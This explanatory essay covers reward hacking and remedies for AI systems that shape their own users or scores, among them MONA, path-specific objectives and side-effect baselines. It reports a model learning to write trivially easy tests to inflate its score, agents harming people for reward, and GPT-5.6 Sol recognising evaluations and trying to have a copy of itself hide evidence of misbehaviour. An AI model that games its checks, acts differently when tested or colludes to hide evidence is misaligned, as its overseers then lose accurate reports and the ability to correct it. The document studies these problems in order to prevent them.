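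Farquhar, Varma and colleagues ran an experiment that shows how this can happen. A language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A separate model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests. Its measured score was high, but its code did badly on better tests the researchers had held back.

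The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024, and told it to act as a bad programmer at the start so that training had something to improve. The result shows that a system can learn to influence the standard by which it is judged, even when each of its tests is correct, but it doesn't show how often newer models would do this.

Their remedy, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), trains each step only on the reward for that step:

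$$r_{\text{MONA}}=r^I+r^A,$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The test-writing step then gains nothing from making the coding step easier. The researchers gave both methods the same rewards at each step. MONA got a lower measured score but did better on the held-back tests.

For the chatbot, this would mean rewarding it only for the label's accuracy, as judged by someone else, and not for the adjusted score that follows. The chatbot might still learn to fool the judge with a misleading description, because MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. The judge also has to avoid looking at the results. In another experiment, the cheating returned when the researchers based approval on what a fixed model did next.

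A simpler approach is to have someone other than the system record the features before it interacts with the person. If the list of people is also fixed, the predicted outcomes become constants, and subtracting them reduces noise without changing which policy scores best. Suppose half the people would score around 8 and half around 4, and other differences between people add a variance of 1. The raw outcomes then have a variance of 5 and the adjusted ones 1. Designers who compare two versions on separate random groups would need only a fifth as many people for the same precision.

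Risk adjustment is much weaker when membership is open, because a language model reads everything a user writes while the prediction may use only a few recorded fields. The therapy chatbots described earlier learned to recognise the 2 per cent of simulated users who rewarded harmful advice. A system with the same ability could learn to spot people likely to do worse than predicted.

### Scoring with the population held still

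The fourth remedy asks how well a policy would do with the population that a default policy would have produced. Let $Z_\pi$ describe the population under policy $\pi$, including who uses the system and what they want, and let $\bar\pi$ be the default policy. If $U$ is the score for a given policy and population, the objective is

$$J_{\text{counterfactual}}(\pi)=E\left[U\big(\pi,Z_{\bar\pi}\big)\right].$$

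Here the designers replace the population that the policy produces with the one that the default policy would produce. Only subtracting the default policy's average score would not change the incentive, because that score is a constant.

In the earlier example, a news site's accuracy rose from 60 to 69 per cent only because a new front page drove away 30 of its less predictable readers. If all 100 readers would have stayed under the old page, the new page still scores 60 per cent. If it also raised accuracy for the less predictable readers from 40 to 50 per cent, it would score 65 per cent. But the designers would have to estimate the new page's accuracy for the 30 readers who left.

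Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, set out a general method. The designers first draw a diagram of what causes what. They then mark the parts of the world that are "delicate", meaning that it is hard to specify what they should be like and easy to do harm by manipulating them deliberately. When training scores an action $a$, it uses the values that the delicate parts would have taken after a default action $\bar a$. The score is

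$$U_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a},$$

which is the result of taking action $a$ now and following policy $\pi$ later, while the delicate state $Z$ develops as it would have after $\bar a$. An action can still earn credit through every other path in the diagram.

In their first test, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. If the designers treat the person's position as delicate, they score the short path during training as though the person were still there. The agent then gains nothing by pushing the person away, so it takes the long path.

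But if the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short path, because it responds to the world as it now is. A recommender trained this way would likewise have no reason to drive difficult users away, but also no reason to bring them back if something else made them leave.

The researchers suggest three ways to estimate the population under the default.

| Method | Estimate | When it is suitable |
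|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Simulate what would happen under a trusted policy | When a good simulator of the whole system exists |
| State baseline | Apply a rule for how the population usually changes | When past trends are well understood |
| Fixed state | Keep the population as it is now | When little would change anyway |

They tried all three in the simulated news site built by Krueger and colleagues. Each slowed the drift in readers' interests without much loss of accuracy and added less than 15 per cent to the training time. The policy baseline, which used random recommendations, did slightly better than the others. Context swapping, the remedy Krueger and colleagues had proposed, slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it.

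This experiment did not test whether the method prevents a system from choosing its users. The researchers treated readers' interests as delicate, but not their loyalty, which determined how often each type of reader returned. They considered it fine for a site to build loyalty through good service. The readership changed about as much as under ordinary training. To remove the selection incentive, they would have had to treat loyalty as delicate too, but then the system would get no credit for attracting people through good service or for people who would exist only because of the system.

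### Why the default population is hard to estimate

A designer can estimate the effect of a single step by experiment, but this usually fails over several steps. Suppose an article makes a reader better informed, which affects both what she clicks next and whether she comes back. The designer wants to credit the effect on her clicks and ignore the effect on her return. No experiment can make her better informed when she chooses what to click but uninformed when she decides whether to come back. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt say that designers need further assumptions or a simulator, so the score can be only as reliable as those assumptions.

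The method also requires "stability", meaning that the delicate parts come to little harm when nobody is trying to change them. People's political views may be fairly stable, since they already withstand influence from many directions. Readers' interests in the simulation were not stable, since even random recommendations changed them. Membership may be unstable too. In the simulations by Hashimoto and colleagues, badly served groups shrank even though training gave no reward for driving them away, so removing such a reward would not have kept them.

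Designers can avoid the simulator by randomly assigning some users to the default policy. That group shows which kinds of users would have stayed under the default, and designers can use this to reweight the new system's users. Suppose 50 easy and 50 hard users would stay under the default policy, and 50 easy and 20 hard users stay under the new one. Giving each remaining hard user a weight of 2.5 makes the hard group count as 50 people again. This works only if the 20 who stayed resemble the 30 who left. If the system drove away the least satisfied hard users, the reweighted average will be too high, and following up the people who left would be better than reweighting.

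### Natural shifts in what people want

A recommender's designers need to choose a default before they can say how much it has changed its users. Carroll and colleagues, whose method for predicting such changes appeared in the last section, use a recommender that shows items at random. They call the changes it produces natural preference shifts. Their training objective at each step is

$$E\left[v_t(p_{\text{now}})+w_1\,v_t(p_{\text{start}})+w_2\,v_t(p_{\text{random}})\right].$$

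Here $v_t(p)$ is how highly a user with preferences $p$ would rate the item that the actual user picked at step $t$ under the new policy. The first term uses her current preferences, the second her initial ones, and the third those she would have had with random recommendations. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ control how much the last two terms count. A system that makes a user love something she would otherwise have disliked scores higher on the first term but lower on the other two.

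They compared two recommenders that planned ahead, using simulated users whose true preferences the researchers knew.

| How the researchers rated the chosen items | Trained on engagement alone | Trained on all three terms |
|---|---|---|
| By current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By natural preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The second system served its users' initial and natural preferences far better, which is unsurprising because the researchers trained it on both. The loss of engagement was about 30 per cent, which they describe as slight but many companies would refuse to accept. When they trained both systems on a learned model of the users instead, the loss was about 14 per cent, and most of the benefit remained. They had also designed the simulation to reward changing people's preferences.

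Random recommendations are a questionable default. In the simulation, they also shifted users' preferences, though towards a different region from the one the engagement-seeking system favoured. On a real site, they would mostly show whatever kind of item was most common. The objective also penalises changes in users' preferences but not the loss of users, so a system could still gain by losing those who were hard to please.

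Carroll, Foote and colleagues later compared eight possible objectives for AI systems when people's preferences can change. One judges every action by the preferences a person would have had without the system. This objective can still reward harmful influence. In an example they adapt from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but does nothing about it. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life. Without the assistant, he would have kept his ambition, so the objective rewards the assistant for pushing him into poetry and keeping him there.

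A stricter objective allows only policies that leave preferences to develop as they would have done anyway. In most of the researchers' examples, the best such policy was to do nothing. Another allows influence if the result is at least as good as inaction by the standards of every set of preferences the person could come to have. This would allow some teaching and therapy, but a single strongly opposed set of preferences can again leave inaction as the only option. The researchers conclude that all eight objectives either permit undesirable influence or are too cautious, though they hope designers can still find acceptable compromises.

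### Starting state, inaction and stepwise inaction

Research on side effects started from a different problem, which was how to stop a robot from breaking things that its designers forgot to mention. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward:

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the state of the world after the action, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures how far apart they are, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. They compared three baselines in small simulated worlds. The last column shows each baseline applied to a clinic that loses points when its patient list differs from the baseline.

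| Baseline | What it compares the world with | Problem | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The agent interferes with changes that it did not cause | It keeps recovered patients from leaving |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own good work to get back to the baseline | It has a reason to let a patient die after earning credit for saving her |
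| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Harm that inaction would cause goes unpenalised | It can let a patient die if she would also die when it does nothing |

The researchers demonstrated the first problem with an agent in a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, where a dish moves towards a hungry customer who will eat it. Under some penalties based on the starting state, the agent removed the dish because eating it would be an irreversible change, although removing it did not help with the agent's task.

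For the second problem, they put a vase on a belt and rewarded the agent for rescuing it before it fell off and broke. Under most penalties based on inaction, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and then put the vase back. The vase broke in the baseline, so an intact vase kept adding to the penalty.

The stepwise baseline avoided both problems in these tests because the agent is penalized for each change only once, when it makes it. But comparing the effects of acting and doing nothing immediately after that step would miss delayed harm, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on a belt. The researchers therefore compare what would happen later in each case if the agent did nothing from then on. A recommender would similarly need to count users who leave next month because of something it showed them today.

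Doing nothing can also be a bad default. The researchers give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. The car will crash if the agent stops steering, so a penalty measured against doing nothing excludes any damage that the crash would have caused. Following the road would be a better default, but each task needs its own. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by the researcher Vanessa Kosoy to compare an agent with one that hands every decision to a human. This may suit an AI doctor better than inaction, though it requires estimating what the human would have done.

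How the difference from the baseline is measured matters as much as the baseline itself. One measure in the 2018 tests depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state, so it gave the maximum penalty for any irreversible change. Breaking one vase was penalised as heavily as breaking a hundred. If a company penalised changes in its user list this way, its system would have no incentive to stop after losing the first user.

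These tests are useful warnings about badly chosen baselines, but they used tiny grids and a perfect model of what would happen if the agent did nothing, so they do not show that the stepwise version would work with real users. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* also distinguishes using a baseline to limit an agent's impact from using one to judge how well the agent performs. A clinic that helped nobody could leave the world exactly at its baseline and get no impact penalty.

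### Wider searches for loopholes

These remedies will arguably work less well for AI systems than for hospitals or schools. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues cite Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought the move was a mistake and only later understood that it was brilliant. If training can find a winning move that experts do not recognise, it may also find a way to raise a badly designed score without the designers noticing.

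Human staff also have motives besides the score. Some caseworkers in the American job-training programme seem to have favoured the applicants with the worst prospects, although this made their centres' targets harder to reach. An AI system has such a counterweight only if its training produced one. A loophole can also spread faster with AI, because a company can give every user the same new version within hours, whereas a trick used at one hospital spreads only when people elsewhere copy it.

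The contrast is easy to exaggerate. Over many years, health insurers very skilfully found thousands of ways to record extra illnesses. Several of the AI loopholes described above were fairly crude, such as writing easy tests or reading hidden code. A company can also correct every copy of a system at once, which is harder with thousands of hospitals.

Designers can limit which strategies a system finds by changing how they train it, for instance by using MONA, but the system would then also miss good strategies that no overseer could recognise in advance. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues thought in 2025 that MONA was not worth this drawback for the systems of the time, and recommended better monitoring first. METR's difficulties with GPT-5.6 Sol a year later suggest that monitoring remains necessary, but they do not show that MONA would have worked better.

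### Logging, randomising and rerunning

AI designers have a large advantage over hospital regulators because they can copy a system and test it repeatedly under controlled conditions. Nobody can send the same patient back to the same surgeon and change only how the surgeon is scored.

*Instrumental Choices* (2026) uses this advantage to study why agents take shortcuts. The agent is allowed to take the same kind of action in both versions of a test, but the action helps with the task in only one. If the agent takes it more often when it helps, the action's usefulness probably explains the difference. Designers could test for selection in the same way, by giving only one of two systems an incentive to lose a difficult user and comparing how they treat her. They would need to train the two systems separately, because a habit learned in training may persist after the incentive is removed.

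Language models choose their words partly at random, so a second run can differ from the first even if nothing has changed, and rerunning a system is not always enough to explain a particular event. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, estimate what would have happened on the same occasion if the user had worded a request differently. Their method gives a set of possible outcomes that contains the true one with high probability, and it did better than simple reruns in a test on controlling a wireless network. Designers who only need an average effect can run each version many times.

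Holding the wrong thing constant can also produce misleading answers. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) criticises methods that work on tokens, the small pieces of text a model produces. Suppose an agent chose "option 2" when that was the cautious choice. If option 2 is reckless in the new situation, a token-based method may still predict that the agent would choose it, because the words are the same. The paper proposes comparing the meaning of the choices instead.

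These advantages are greatest for tasks done entirely on a computer, such as writing code, because the designers can restore the starting conditions, assign tasks at random and keep complete logs. When the outcome is a person's health or wellbeing, they can still randomise, but they can't return the person to her state before the first conversation. They can use simulated users instead, but any errors in the simulation will then affect the score.

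The system may also behave differently when it recognises a test. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself hide evidence of misbehaviour. Results from reruns are therefore more trustworthy if the tests look like ordinary use and the system cannot alter the logs.
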